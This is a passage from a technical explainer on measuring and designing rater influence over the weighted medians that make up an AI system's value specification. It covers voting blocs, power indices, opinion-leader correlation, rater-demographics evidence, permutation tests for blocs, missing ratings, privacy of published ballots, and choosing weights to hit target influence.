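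Agreement doesn't change the four raters' joint reach. They can move the median anywhere between the lowest and highest of the other five ratings, and the distance between those two averages 0.667. Agreement does mean that they actually use this reach, and it makes their presence on the panel matter more. If all four leave, the median moves by 0.238 on average when they agree but only 0.095 when they disagree, because differing ratings partly offset each other.

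One member's reach falls, however. If two of the other five ratings are on one side of the bloc's rating and three are on the other, the median stays at the bloc's rating even when one member changes theirs, because the other three members still share it. This happens in two of the six stretches. In the other four, the member's reach is the gap between two neighbouring ratings, which averages 1/7. The expected reach is therefore 4/6 × 1/7, or about 0.095.

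That figure applies if the other three members keep their ratings when the fourth member's rating changes. If they instead copied the fourth member's new rating, that member's expected reach would be 0.667. An auditor can't tell from the ratings alone which figure applies, because the four would agree on every item in either case.

Members can also gain influence by making a binding agreement to vote together. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers nine voters who each have a 0.273 chance of deciding a yes/no vote when each voter's preference is a coin toss. If three of them agree to cast all three votes for whatever the majority of the three prefers, each member's chance rises to 0.391 and each outsider's falls to 0.156. A member gains because they need only one of the other two to agree with them to control all three votes. If five voters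 form a bloc instead, each member's chance is 0.375 and each outsider's is zero.

The equivalent for ratings would be three raters who agree to submit the median of their three true opinions. On the panel with uniform ratings, each member's expected reach would rise from 0.111 to 0.183, and each outsider's would fall to 0.075. The total over the nine raters is 1 with or without the bloc, so the members together gain what the outsiders lose. If the outsiders responded by forming two blocs of three, everyone's expected reach would return to 0.111. Gelman's coin-tossing voters end up worse off with three blocs than with none, at 0.250 instead of 0.273, which is why he compares voting blocs to a prisoner's dilemma.

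### What a bloc does to the other raters

If D and E always agree in the earlier panel with weights 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, they act like one rater with a weight of 2. A can then form a majority with B, with C or with the pair, and can be outvoted only if all of them are on the other side. When D and E could disagree, B and C needed only one of them to outvote A. A's Shapley-Shubik index therefore rises from 0.400 to 0.500, even though nothing about A has changed.

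Other pairs have quite different effects.

| Pair that always agrees | Pair's joint index, if independent | Pair's joint index, as a bloc | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | 0.133 | 0.167 | A rises from 0.400 to 0.500; B and C fall from 0.233 to 0.167 |
| B and C | 0.467 | 0.500 | A falls from 0.400 to 0.167; D and E rise from 0.067 to 0.167 |
| B and D | 0.300 | 0.333 | A falls from 0.400 to 0.333; C rises from 0.233 to 0.333; E falls from 0.067 to 0 |

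In each case the pair gains only 0.033, while some of the other raters gain or lose much more. If B and C agree, A has no more influence than D or E, even though A has three times the weight of either. If B and D agree, E can never change the result.

Agreement can even reduce a bloc's pivot share. In Kurz's panel with weights 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the heavy rater has an index of 0.6 and each light rater has an index of 0.1. If two of the light raters always agree, their joint index falls from 0.2 to 0.167. The heavy rater's index also falls, to 0.5, while the index of each remaining light rater rises to 0.167.

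These figures apply when the bloc acts as a single rater and everyone else is independent of it. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) offers a method for raters who agree often but not always. The analyst gives every possible group a cohesion score, and groups with higher scores count for more. In the version based on the Penrose-Banzhaf index, the probability of a group is proportional to its cohesion score raised to a chosen power. With equal scores, A's index on the panel is the usual 0.625. If groups that contain only one of D and E have half the weight of the rest, it becomes 0.667. If those groups have zero weight, it becomes 0.750, the same as when D and E are a single rater.

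The scores are hard to choose. Pitz and Ferraz illustrate their method with the German and French parliaments, where some parties openly refuse to work with others. A panel of raters has no divisions this visible, so its organisers would have to estimate cohesion from earlier ratings, and the index would depend on those estimates.

### Partial agreement and opinion leaders

Political scientists often model dependence between voters with an opinion leader, who has no vote but whom each voter copies with some probability π. Otherwise the voter relies on a private judgement. Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* that the correlation between any two yes/no votes is π² if the leader is exactly as likely as the voters to be right and the private judgements are independent. This is because two voters match because of the leader only when both copy, which happens with probability π². The formula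 also holds for ratings if the leader's ratings have the same average and spread as the raters' own.

Suppose four of the nine raters follow a leader in this way. The next table gives the results for different values of π. The leader's reach is how far the leader could move an item's median by changing one opinion, which the followers on that item would copy.

| Chance of copying the leader | Correlation among the four | Joint pivot share of the four | Leader's expected reach |
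|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.444 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.486 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.536 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.614 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.67 |

Moderate correlation changes the pivot share much less than perfect agreement does. At a correlation of 0.25, the four gain only about 4 percentage points. But the leader, who has no weight, already has an expected reach of 0.27, more than twice the 0.111 of a rater on an independent panel. Someone without a vote can therefore have more influence over the specification than anyone with one, and this influence can't be calculated from the weights.

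Even low correlation weakens the argument that a large panel will find the right answer. Karge starts from a theorem about voters who choose among several options, one of which is correct. If voters are on average 30 percentage points more likely to approve the correct option than any other, the theorem guarantees near-certain success for a large enough group only when π is below about 0.23, which means a correlation below about 0.05. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a group with a higher correlation might still do well.

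### Evidence from people who rate AI answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI answers to prompts about gender. They used five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so that participants would see a wide range of problems. About three people rated each of the 1,761 different pairs of prompt and answer.

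On average, the raters of a pair gave differing scores in 85.3% of cases. Some of the disagreement followed group lines:

- Men rated the answers 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did.
- Conservatives rated them 27.9% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.
- Black participants rated them 58% more sensitive and 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.
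- People aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than younger participants did.

The percentages come from a regression model for ordered categories. Such models estimate the odds of a higher rating, so the percentages are probably changes in odds, not in points on the scale.

These differences in average ratings don't by themselves make a group a bloc. If men rated every answer half a point lower than women, the two groups would still agree about which answers were worse, and their ratings would be perfectly correlated. A constant difference like this still affects pivot shares, because the ratings are no longer exchangeable.

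Ali and colleagues found limited agreement about toxicity within the groups. They measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among White and 0.44 among Black participants. These groups agreed far less than the four raters who always agree. If we treat alpha as a rough correlation and assume that none of the agreement extended to people outside the group, the four-of-nine example suggests a joint pivot share of about 0.5 instead of 0.444.

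The true effect is probably smaller, because people in different groups presumably agree to some extent about which answers are toxic. A group is a bloc to the extent that its members agree more with each other than with people outside it, and the main text of the study doesn't report how much people in different groups agree. We also can't tell much from the data about whether two particular people tend to agree, because that would require many items that both had rated, and each person rated only five pairs.

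The study shows that the choice of raters affects a trained model. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, then scored the results with GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings had a similar advantage over those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. Each group's feedback affected only the quality that its members had rated.

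The method for combining disagreeing ratings mattered too. The researchers trained models to be less toxic on five versions of the data, which produced these reductions compared with an untrained copy:

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest category | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
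| Only pairs on which all raters agree | 0.039 |

The experiment did not include a median. Majority vote is the closest substitute, since the median of three ratings equals the majority's rating whenever two of the three are the same. Majority vote did worse than the average, which hints that a median could also lose useful information when there are only three raters per item. But the experiment measured how much less toxic the model became, not how faithfully it reflected the raters, and a rule that follows the raters closely may not produce the least toxic model.

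### Where the correlation might come from

Shared swings in opinion are well documented for voters, and Ali and colleagues measured average differences between groups of raters. Other proposed causes of correlation among raters have much less evidence.

Shared working conditions could also make raters' preferences correlated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who rate AI outputs under stress may come to prefer different answers, such as ones that offer immediate emotional support. Many raters work for the same contractors, on the same schedules and with the same disturbing material, so their preferences could shift together. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and notes that nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who rank AI answers for training. Most of the evidence for psychological strain comes from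 content moderators.

They calculate how much correlation could matter using the design effect, a standard formula in survey statistics. If raters work in clusters of *n* people and have a correlation of ρ within each cluster, the variance of an average is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent raters. For clusters of 200 and an illustrative correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. This comparison describes the precision of the average and doesn't mean that the other 952 raters have no influence.

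Shared instructions could have a similar effect. Ali and colleagues gave all their participants the same definitions of toxicity and the other qualities so that everyone would interpret the scale the same way. If a definition is biased in one direction, it may bias all the ratings in that direction. Because the study didn't vary the definitions, it can't show how strong this effect is.

Measures of rater influence do not detect a change that shifts every rating by the same amount. Suppose a new definition of candour leads every rater to score it one point higher. The median rises by one point, but each rater's reach, removal effect and pivot share stay the same. The person who wrote the definition has changed the specification more than most raters could, but would not appear in a report on the raters.

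When the raters are language models, shared training data or a shared base model could lead them to make the same errors. The evidence for this is indirect. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Zhang and others, in which 21 leading language models varied much less in their preferences than 15,000 people from five countries. A panel of models may therefore act more like a single heavily weighted rater than its size suggests. The frequent ties at the median in Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's panel may be a sign of this, but they could also have occurred because the models used only a few points on the scale or because they correctly judged most of the answers harmless. Telling shared errors apart from correct agreement would require an independent standard, such as physicians' ratings of the same answers.

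### Does agreement show collusion?

Two raters can agree on most items without having any contact. Suppose 101 people independently rate 20 items on a five-point scale, choosing the five points with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. Any two raters will match on about 5 items on average. But there are 5,050 pairs, and one or two of them can be expected to match on 13 or more items by chance. An auditor who accused the most similar pair of colluding would therefore often accuse innocent people.

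Real raters will match more often than this, because they share opinions about the items. The common-factor model and the opinion-leader model can produce the same correlation. A correlation of 0.25 might mean that two people each copy the same leader half the time, or that each formed their own opinion of items that are generally popular or unpopular. The difference shows up only if something changes, such as the leader's opinion or the wording of the raters' instructions.

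Collusion doesn't always produce agreement either. If a group of nurses conspires to push the candour median as high as they can, any ratings at or above the highest point they can reach have the same effect, so one nurse can say 8, another 9 and another 10. An auditor who looked only for identical ratings would miss them, and might instead flag colleagues who had all sincerely said 7.

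## Carrying out an influence audit

Someone who wants to know who shaped a published value specification can work in this order:

1. Fix the question. Choose the raters or groups to study and the measure that fits the worry, such as reach for bribery or removal effects for who was invited. Decide whether the answer should describe only these items or also others like them.
2. Obtain the table of ratings, with a row for each rater and a column for each item, along with the weights, the tie rule and the treatment of blanks.
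3. Recompute every published median.
4. Compute the measures for individuals and groups, and a flip margin for each item.
5. Compare the measures with what they would be if the ratings had fallen to the raters at random.
6. Estimate how much the figures would change with other items or other raters.
7. Report the measures with their baselines and margins of error, and mark any group the auditor thought of only after seeing the ratings.

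### Reproducing the published medians

If even one recomputed median differs from the published one, the auditor may have the wrong weights or tie rule, and the influence figures may describe a rule that nobody used. There seems to be no public table of this kind for an AI system's values, but the funding votes of Optimism are a useful parallel. Optimism is an online collective that rewards software projects for what they have already contributed to its blockchain network. Its voters, called badgeholders, have equal votes. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules of the first four rounds, and Rounds 3 and 4 used medians.

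The way blanks are treated can greatly change a project's median. The Round 3 formula counted only the voters who had given the project tokens. Suppose 40 of 100 voters gave a project tokens, with a median of 10,000, and the other 60 left it blank. The median is 10,000, but it would be 0 if blanks counted as zeros. A voter who wanted the project to get less had to give it a small amount, because giving it nothing had no effect on the median.

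Optimism also processed the medians before paying anyone. In Round 4 it rescaled them to fit a budget of 10 million of its tokens (OP), with a maximum of 500,000 and a minimum of 1,000 for each project, according to Optimism's *Retro Funding 4*. As with the four friends' rescaled priorities, each project's payment also depended on the other projects' medians. The formulas for reach apply only to the medians before rescaling, so the auditor has to rerun the whole calculation for each change. Anyone with the ballots can do this for Round 3, using the code and results linked from Optimism's *RetroPGF 3 results in numbers*.

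The columns of the table aren't always what people rated. In Round 4, badgeholders chose and weighted measures of impact instead of voting on projects, and the results came from the medians of the token amounts that their ballots implied, as Optimism's *CITIZENS HOUSE* explains. A voter couldn't raise one project's amount without also changing the amounts for other projects that scored well on the same measures. Reach computed project by project can therefore overstate what a voter could have done. The same problem would arise if the organisers of a value specification derived ratings of many behaviours from a short questionnaire.

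### What can an outsider check?

An outside auditor may not get the individual ratings. How much they can still do depends on what the organisers publish.

| Published information | What an outsider can work out |
|---|---|
| Weights and medians | Power indices, and which raters could never change a median |
| Total weight on each rating, for every item | The medians and flip margins |
| The same totals for each group | Each group's reach and removal effect |
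| Every rating, with codes instead of names | All the measures, including pivot shares and tests for blocs |

Group totals are enough for group measures because a group's reach depends only on how the other raters' weight is spread over the scale. Individual raters can also audit themselves from the overall totals by subtracting their own weight from the total at the rating they gave and finding their two limits in what remains.

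None of this information shows that the ratings are genuine. For Round 3, Optimism announced a grant for zero-knowledge proofs, which let outsiders verify a calculation without seeing its confidential data. The proofs were meant to cover the voters' signatures and the counting of each vote. A proof of the medians wouldn't reveal who influenced them, but an organiser could in principle use the same method to prove the influence measures.

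### When most raters choose the same point

On a scale with only five or seven points, a large share of raters may give the median rating, and nearly every individual effect is then zero. Suppose ratings of 3 or below hold 30% of the weight and ratings of 4 or below hold 85%. The median is then 4, and a rater with 1% of the weight has no reach and no removal effect, whatever rating they gave.

The flip margin is more informative. It is the amount of weight that must move to shift the median to the next point on the scale. For the median to be 3, ratings of 3 or below must have half the weight, so another 20% has to move down from 4 or above. For the median to be 5, ratings of 4 or below must have less than half, so just over 35% has to move up to 5 or above. The two margins add up to 55%, which is the weight on the current median.

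To find the fewest raters who could lower the median to 3:

1. List the raters who said 4 or above, with the heaviest first.
2. Go down the list until their combined weight reaches 20% of the total.

To find the smallest group that could raise the median to 5, an auditor lists the raters who said 4 or below, from heaviest to lightest, and stops when their combined weight exceeds 35%. No smaller group could do it, because no other group of the same size on the list has more combined weight. With 1,000 equally weighted raters, it takes 200 people to lower the median and 351 to raise it. But if the three heaviest raters at 4 or above hold 8%, 7% and 5% of the weight, those three can lower it.

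Moving the median by removing raters takes twice as much weight as changing their ratings, 40% to lower it and just over 70% to raise it, because a rater who leaves takes weight from one side without adding it to the other. Briman and colleagues use similar measures to compare voting rules. Their cost of bribery is the smallest change to the ballots that raises a project's funding by a given amount, and their cost of control is the smallest number of voters who must be added or removed to do the same. They also measure the largest shift that any single voter could cause. These measures describe how exposed a rule is to manipulation, but an audit of each voter's influence would need more detail.

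A short published summary can be enough to find a flip margin. In Round 6, Optimism's voters also set the total budget, which was the median of their choices between 1.1 and 3.5 million OP. Open Source Observer reports that 61 of 138 voters chose between 1 and 2 million. If all 138 votes counted equally, the median was above 2 million, since 61 is less than half. Under the lower-value tie rule, eight of the other 77 voters could have brought it down to 2 million or less.

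Pivot shares also need adjusting when raters tie at the median. One solution is to line up the tied raters in every possible order and credit each with the fraction of orders in which they bring the running total to half. On the five-rater panel's privacy item, E said 2 and the others all said 7. A then gets 0.42, B and C get 0.25 each, D gets 0.08, and E gets nothing.

### Dealing the ratings out again at random

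A pivot share of 0.2 could be high for one rater and low for another, so the auditor needs a baseline. A simple way to get one is to randomly shuffle each item's ratings among the people who rated it, keeping each person's weight fixed. The auditor then recomputes the measures and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times.

If no ratings are tied, every ordering of the raters is then equally likely, so each rater's expected pivot share equals their Shapley-Shubik index. This also holds with ties if the auditor divides the credit by random order. Expected reach usually has to come from the simulation, which preserves the gaps between the ratings, so an item that split the panel into two camps still does.

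For a panel of five, one can work out the averages exactly. These are for its four items, candour, brevity, privacy and obedience:

| Rater | Average reach, observed | Average reach, ratings dealt at random |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4.1 |
| B | 3.25 | 2.4 |
| C | 3.75 | 2.4 |
| D | 1 | 0.7 |
| E | 2.5 | 0.7 |

E's average reach is more than three times its baseline, but E would average 2.5 or more in about 5% of random deals. This is very weak evidence if the auditor picked E out of five raters because its figure looked high.

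With more items, a gap between the observed and baseline figures can be convincing evidence that the raters aren't exchangeable, but it doesn't explain why. A rater who is pivotal unusually often may hold moderate views, belong to a bloc, or copy someone else's answers. A rater who is hardly ever pivotal may simply score everything high.

### Follow-up tests for blocs

The auditor can narrow down the explanations by first subtracting each item's average from its ratings, which removes the item's general popularity. Subtracting each rater's average from what is left then removes any habit of scoring high or low. If two raters' remainders, or residuals, rise and fall together, the pair agree more than the items' popularity can explain.

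The baseline for correlations between raters' residuals should be below zero. The residuals on an item must add up to zero, so those of independent raters have an average correlation of −1/(*n* − 1) in a panel of *n*, which is −0.25 for five raters and −0.01 for 101. Randomly reassigning the ratings among raters and recomputing the residuals gives a baseline that accounts for this.

Searching for the most similar pair is still risky, because some pairs will match closely by chance. With 101 independent raters and 50 items, the highest correlation between two raters' residuals will be around 0.5. The auditor can guard against this by looking for blocs using half of the items and testing them on the other half. Open Source Observer used clustering to identify three "blocs" among the 108 people who voted in Optimism's Round 4. Clustering methods tend to find groups even in data that has none,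 so an auditor would want to find the same three groups in new votes before treating them as blocs.

Testing a known group, such as women or people under 30, requires a different shuffle. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, keep all of each rater's ratings together and shuffle only the demographic labels. This preserves each rater's habits and tests whether the real groups differ from random groups of the same size. On a panel with unequal weights, the auditor should swap labels only between raters of equal or similar weight. Otherwise a group could appear unusual only because its members have heavy weights.

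Prabhakaran and colleagues divide the agreement within a group by the agreement between its members and everyone else, so a group whose members agree with each other about as much as with outsiders scores about 1. In one of their datasets, 104 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. White men scored 1.26, White women 0.75 and Asian women 0.54. The score for White raters as a whole, 0.91, hid the difference between White men and White women. The researchers say White men were cohesive because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". So a group can look like a bloc because its members share a general leaning.

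Testing many groups will produce false alarms. If no group has any real effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore also apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the *m* test results from smallest to largest p-value, which is the share of shuffles more extreme than the real data. It then accepts every result up to and including the last one whose p-value is at most 5% times its rank divided by *m*. In their main table for the safety ratings, 17 results passed the ordinary 5% threshold and only 2 passed the corrected one.

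The p-value in *GRASP* counts only the shuffles beyond the observed value, on whichever side that value falls, so about 10% of tests will give a p-value below 5% by chance. Auditors who borrow the method should double the p-value to correct for this.

### How many items are enough?

The pivot shares have no sampling error if they only describe who was pivotal on the 50 items of a finished specification, but they do if the auditor uses them to estimate how influential the raters would be on other items of the same kind.

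Each rater on a panel of nine equal raters has an expected pivot share of 0.111. Over 50 independent items, the standard error is √(0.111 × 0.889/50), or about 0.044. An observed share from 0.02 to 0.20 would be unsurprising, and halving the standard error takes 200 items.

Whether 50 items can reveal a bloc depends on how closely its members agree. In the earlier example of four raters out of nine, perfect agreement raised the joint pivot share from 0.444 to 0.667, which is about three standard errors with 50 items. A correlation of 0.25 raised it only to 0.486, and detecting that increase with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 1,100 items. Few value specifications are likely to be that long, so an audit that finds no bloc rules out only blocs whose members agree closely.

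Related items also provide less information than their number suggests. For example, candour, frankness and willingness to give bad news may get nearly the same ratings from everyone. In an extreme case, Optimism's Round 4 funded 230 projects, but every ballot was based on only 16 measures of impact. Treating the projects as 230 independent items would make the results look far more certain than they are.

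The auditor can estimate the error in the measures by resampling items. To do this, the auditor draws items at random from the list, with repeats allowed, until the new list is as long as the original, and then recomputes the measures. The auditor repeats this many times and uses the spread of the results as the estimate. The auditor should draw closely related items together as a cluster.

Resampling by rater estimates how the figures might differ if the organisers had recruited other people from the same groups. The auditor draws members at random with replacement within each group and rescales their weights so that the group keeps its weight share. This works badly on small panels, because a person drawn twice acts like two raters who always agree. It also can't be used to assess a named individual's influence, which is only defined when that person is on the panel.

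### Missing ratings

Many real tables are mostly empty. *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box*, an analysis of Optimism's Round 3, covers 21,813 votes by more than 100 people on 643 projects, so about two-thirds or more of the possible votes are missing. The two datasets in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) are much sparser. In one, 726 people rated 2,338 items, with 5 to 60 raters per item, and fewer than 3% of the cells are filled. In the other, the median item had three raters.

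An item's median depends only on the people who rated it. The auditor should therefore compute weight shares and power indices separately for each item, and distribute ratings only among that item's raters. Someone who rates a few neglected items can have a large reach on each of them but very little influence over the whole specification, so the report should give two averages for each rater, one over the items they rated and one over all items.

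It also matters why ratings are missing. In Optimism's Round 6, each voter got a randomly assigned category of 20 to 30 projects, so the people who voted on a category should resemble those who didn't. If raters choose their own items, the people who rate obedience may be the ones with the strongest views about it. The auditor can't correct for that without knowing what the others think, but can calculate how far the absent raters could have moved the median as a group. If they hold 20% of the weight, their answers could have put the median anywhere between the 0.375 and 0.625 quantiles of the submitted ratings.

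### From the specification to the deployed system

A rater who moved the candour number by two points may have changed much of what the AI system does, or nothing. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a way to measure the difference. In their model, a system repeatedly chooses between two options, and each option has a list of features, such as how candid and how kind it is. For a choice *z*, α_z is the first option's features minus the second's, and *p*_z is the probability that the system picks the first. The system's impact is

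ψ = average of α_z(*p*_z − 1/2),

taken over the choices it faces in use. To get a person's welfare, one multiplies each part of ψ by how much that person values the feature and adds up the results. A system that chooses by coin toss gives everyone a welfare of zero.

Suppose a system uses the panel's medians, 6 for candour and 7 for kindness, to score its options and always picks the one with the higher score. It faces three kinds of choice equally often.

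| First option compared with the second | Choice if candour is 5 or 6 | Choice if candour is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 more candour, 1 less kindness | First | First |
| 1 more candour, 1 less kindness | Second | First |
| 1 more candour, 2 less kindness | Second | Second |
| Impact (candour, kindness) | (0, 0.33) | (0.33, 0) |

The candour median would be 5 without A and 8 without B. If kindness stays at 7 in both cases, A's presence doesn't change any of the system's choices, while B's changes a third of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues call the resulting change in another person's welfare a participation externality. Rater C values candour at 6 and kindness at 4, so B's presence changes C's welfare by 6 × (−0.33) + 4 × 0.33, a loss of about 0.67.

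Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated these effects from real people's choices about kidney patients, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers. They compared several ways of combining preferences, but not a specification made of weighted medians. Their results suggest that the measure needs a lot of data from each person. They split everyone's choices into two random halves and estimated the effects from each half. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for kidney patients, where people made about 480 choices each. For the other three topics, where people made 45 to 69 choices each, the correlations were 0.46 for food donations, 0.39 for AI answers and 0.08 for trolley problems.

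The model assumes that the features stay fixed and that people's preferences are weighted sums of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that their guarantees become approximate if training also changes how the system represents its options. An auditor of a language model would also need to know which requests it receives in use. If the developers train the language model on the specification, the auditor needs separate training runs with and without a group's ratings. Repeated runs on the same specification would show how much behaviour varies by chance.

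Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, suggest a test that doesn't require modelling people's preferences in terms of features. The auditor runs the system on many requests, with and without one stakeholder's input, and counts how often the stakeholder likes the result with their input at least as much as the one without it. (The printed formula swaps the two results, but the explanation beside it is clear.) The score would depend heavily on which requests the auditor chose. A high score also doesn't prove influence, because a system that ignores everyone would get a perfect score. The auditor should therefore also count how often the stakeholder's input changed the output.

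### What publishing the ratings gives away

Replacing names with codes may not hide who gave which ratings. If A is the only rater with a weight of 3, anyone who knows the weights can pick out A's row. Equal weights help, but a few known answers can still be enough to identify someone. Suppose 1,000 people rate independently and any two of them match on a given item 26% of the time, as in the collusion example. On average, about 0.02 other people would match a given person on all of eight items, so a colleague who remembers eight of someone's answers could usually find the rest. Shared opinions would make people harder to tell apart, but a long specification has many more than eight items to compare.

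An influence report can reveal ratings even if the table stays secret. Saying that C was pivotal on candour reveals that C's rating was 6, and saying that the median would rise without B reveals that B's rating was 6 or lower. Group totals can also reveal ratings. If a report gives the rating totals for all nurses and for nurses under 60, subtracting the second from the first gives the total for the older nurses, which is one person's rating if there is only one older nurse.

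A safer arrangement is to let the auditor see the full table under a confidentiality agreement and to publish item-by-item figures only for groups above a minimum size. Individual raters can receive their own results privately, and the public report can give each rater's average over many items. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor's findings on blocs and pivot shares, unless someone produces a proof of those calculations.

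Secrecy also protects the votes. If ballots are public, a person who bribes or threatens raters can check that they complied, and published flip margins show how many raters it would take to change the result. Optimism made its Round 4 ballots public, arguing that voting on measures of impact instead of projects reduced concerns about coercion and social pressure. That argument doesn't apply to a panel that rates an AI system's obedience directly, particularly if some members work for the company that built it.

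## Setting weights and limits to obtain the intended influence

An audit measures the influence raters had. Organisers designing a panel have the reverse task of deciding how much influence each rater should have and then finding a rule that provides it.

### What should influence track?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, the people whose judgements developers use to train language models. Raters can extend the developers' judgement to cases that the developers have no time to decide. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, which means that their decision gives the developers a reason to act even if the developers disagree.

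If the raters stand in for the designers, each rater's weight should depend on how well they predict how the designers would rate items. The designers can test this by rating some items themselves and comparing the answers. The designers can also overrule the panel at any time, so the raters have influence only because it is convenient for the designers.

If raters supply evidence about a fact, the more accurate ones should count for more. Suppose their errors are independent, centred on the truth and similar in shape, but larger for some raters than for others. In a large panel, the weighted median's variance is then about

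Σ*w*ᵢ² / (4(Σ*w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ)²),

where *f*ᵢ is the density of rater *i*'s ratings at the true value. This is smallest when each weight is proportional to *f*ᵢ. A rater whose errors are half as large has twice the density there and should get twice the weight. (In a weighted mean, the same rater should get four times the weight.) Since pivot shares in a large panel are proportional to weight times density, this rater will be pivotal four times as often.

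If the panel is evidence of what a community thinks, the weights should make the panel resemble the community, and accuracy in this sense doesn't matter. Representativeness also matters if raters have authority. Coyne argues that a single annotator has no authority just from holding the job, but that a random or representative group might, provided the developers have agreed to be bound by it. Equal weights are the natural starting point for such a group. Coyne adds that agreement among raters is a poor test of quality here, because these raters are setting a standard rather than matching an existing one.

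Some people would give more weight to raters with more to lose. In the working paper *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) proposes that a commitment should bind only those who authorised it, with each party's standing weighted by its stake. Taken literally, this requires everyone with a stake to agree, and Farzulla treats majority rule as a relaxation. A stake-weighted median relaxes the principle in the same way, since raters with just over half of the total stake can decide the result. Farzulla also warns that stakes have to be on a common scale before anyone can add them. There is no obvious common unit for a patient's risk of following bad advice and a hospital's risk of losing money, and whoever chooses one largely determines the weights.

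The organisers can choose different aims for different parts of the specification. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the raters' role for each. For example, a panel could use accuracy weights for an item about which medical warnings are necessary and equal weights for an item about how blunt the AI system should be.

### Finding weights that give a target influence

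Suppose the organisers of the five-rater panel chose the weights 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 because they wanted influence in those proportions (0.333, 0.222, 0.222, 0.111 and 0.111). By the Shapley-Shubik index, A, B and C have more influence than intended, and D and E have less. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2016) call the search for weights that produce a desired index the inverse problem in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*.

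With five raters, the organisers can simply check all seven of the rules without ties:

| Weights | Shapley-Shubik indices |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333, 0, 0 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.500, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.200 each |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.300, 0.300, 0.133, 0.133, 0.133 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.600, 0.100, 0.100, 0.100, 0.100 |
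| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.400, 0.233, 0.233, 0.067, 0.067 |

None of these rules produces the intended influence. The current weights come closest, so adjusting them would not help. Allowing ties would add rules, but those rules favour one end of the scale.

The organisers can match the target shares by choosing at random between two of the rules. For each item, before looking at any ratings, they use equal weights with probability 1/3 and the weights 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 with probability 2/3. A's expected pivot share is then 0.2/3 + 0.8/3, or 0.333, and the other raters' shares also match their targets. Raters still have no reason to lie about an item, because the draw doesn't depend on their answers. But they may reasonably complain that their weight on an item they care about was set at random.

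Larger panels have far more rules, and the organisers can search for a good one:

1. Start with weights equal to the target shares.
2. Compute every rater's Shapley-Shubik index.
3. Record the largest gap between an index and its target, and keep the weights if this gap is the smallest so far.
4. Stop if the gap is below a tolerance fixed in advance, such as 0.005, or if the last 50 rounds have brought no improvement.
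5. Otherwise, multiply each weight by its target divided by its index, and return to step 2. If an index is zero, use a small positive number in its place.

The search needs a limit on rounds because it may never settle. On the five-rater panel, the first adjustment raises D's and E's weights so much that the rule becomes the ordinary median, and the second restores the original rule. The search can also miss the best weights, so the organisers should publish the remaining gap. If they estimate the indices by sampling, the tolerance should be at least as large as the sampling error.

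In a panel of hundreds where no rater has much weight, the search is usually unnecessary because the indices are close to the weight shares. Kurz and colleagues stress that the match is exact only in the limit.

### Taking medians in two stages

Organisers who care about groups can take the median of each group's ratings and then a weighted median of those medians. This way, a group's weight doesn't depend on how many of its members take part.

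A weighted median of group medians can differ from the median of everyone's ratings. Suppose three groups of three give the ratings (2, 6, 6), (2, 6, 6) and (1, 1, 1). The group medians are 6, 6 and 1, so with equal weights the result is 6, even though five of the nine people gave ratings of 2 or less. A minority can also control the result more easily. Four of the nine raters can choose any result if they form a majority in two of the groups. With many large groups of equal size and weight, just over a quarter of the raters can be enough, compared with about half under an ordinary median.

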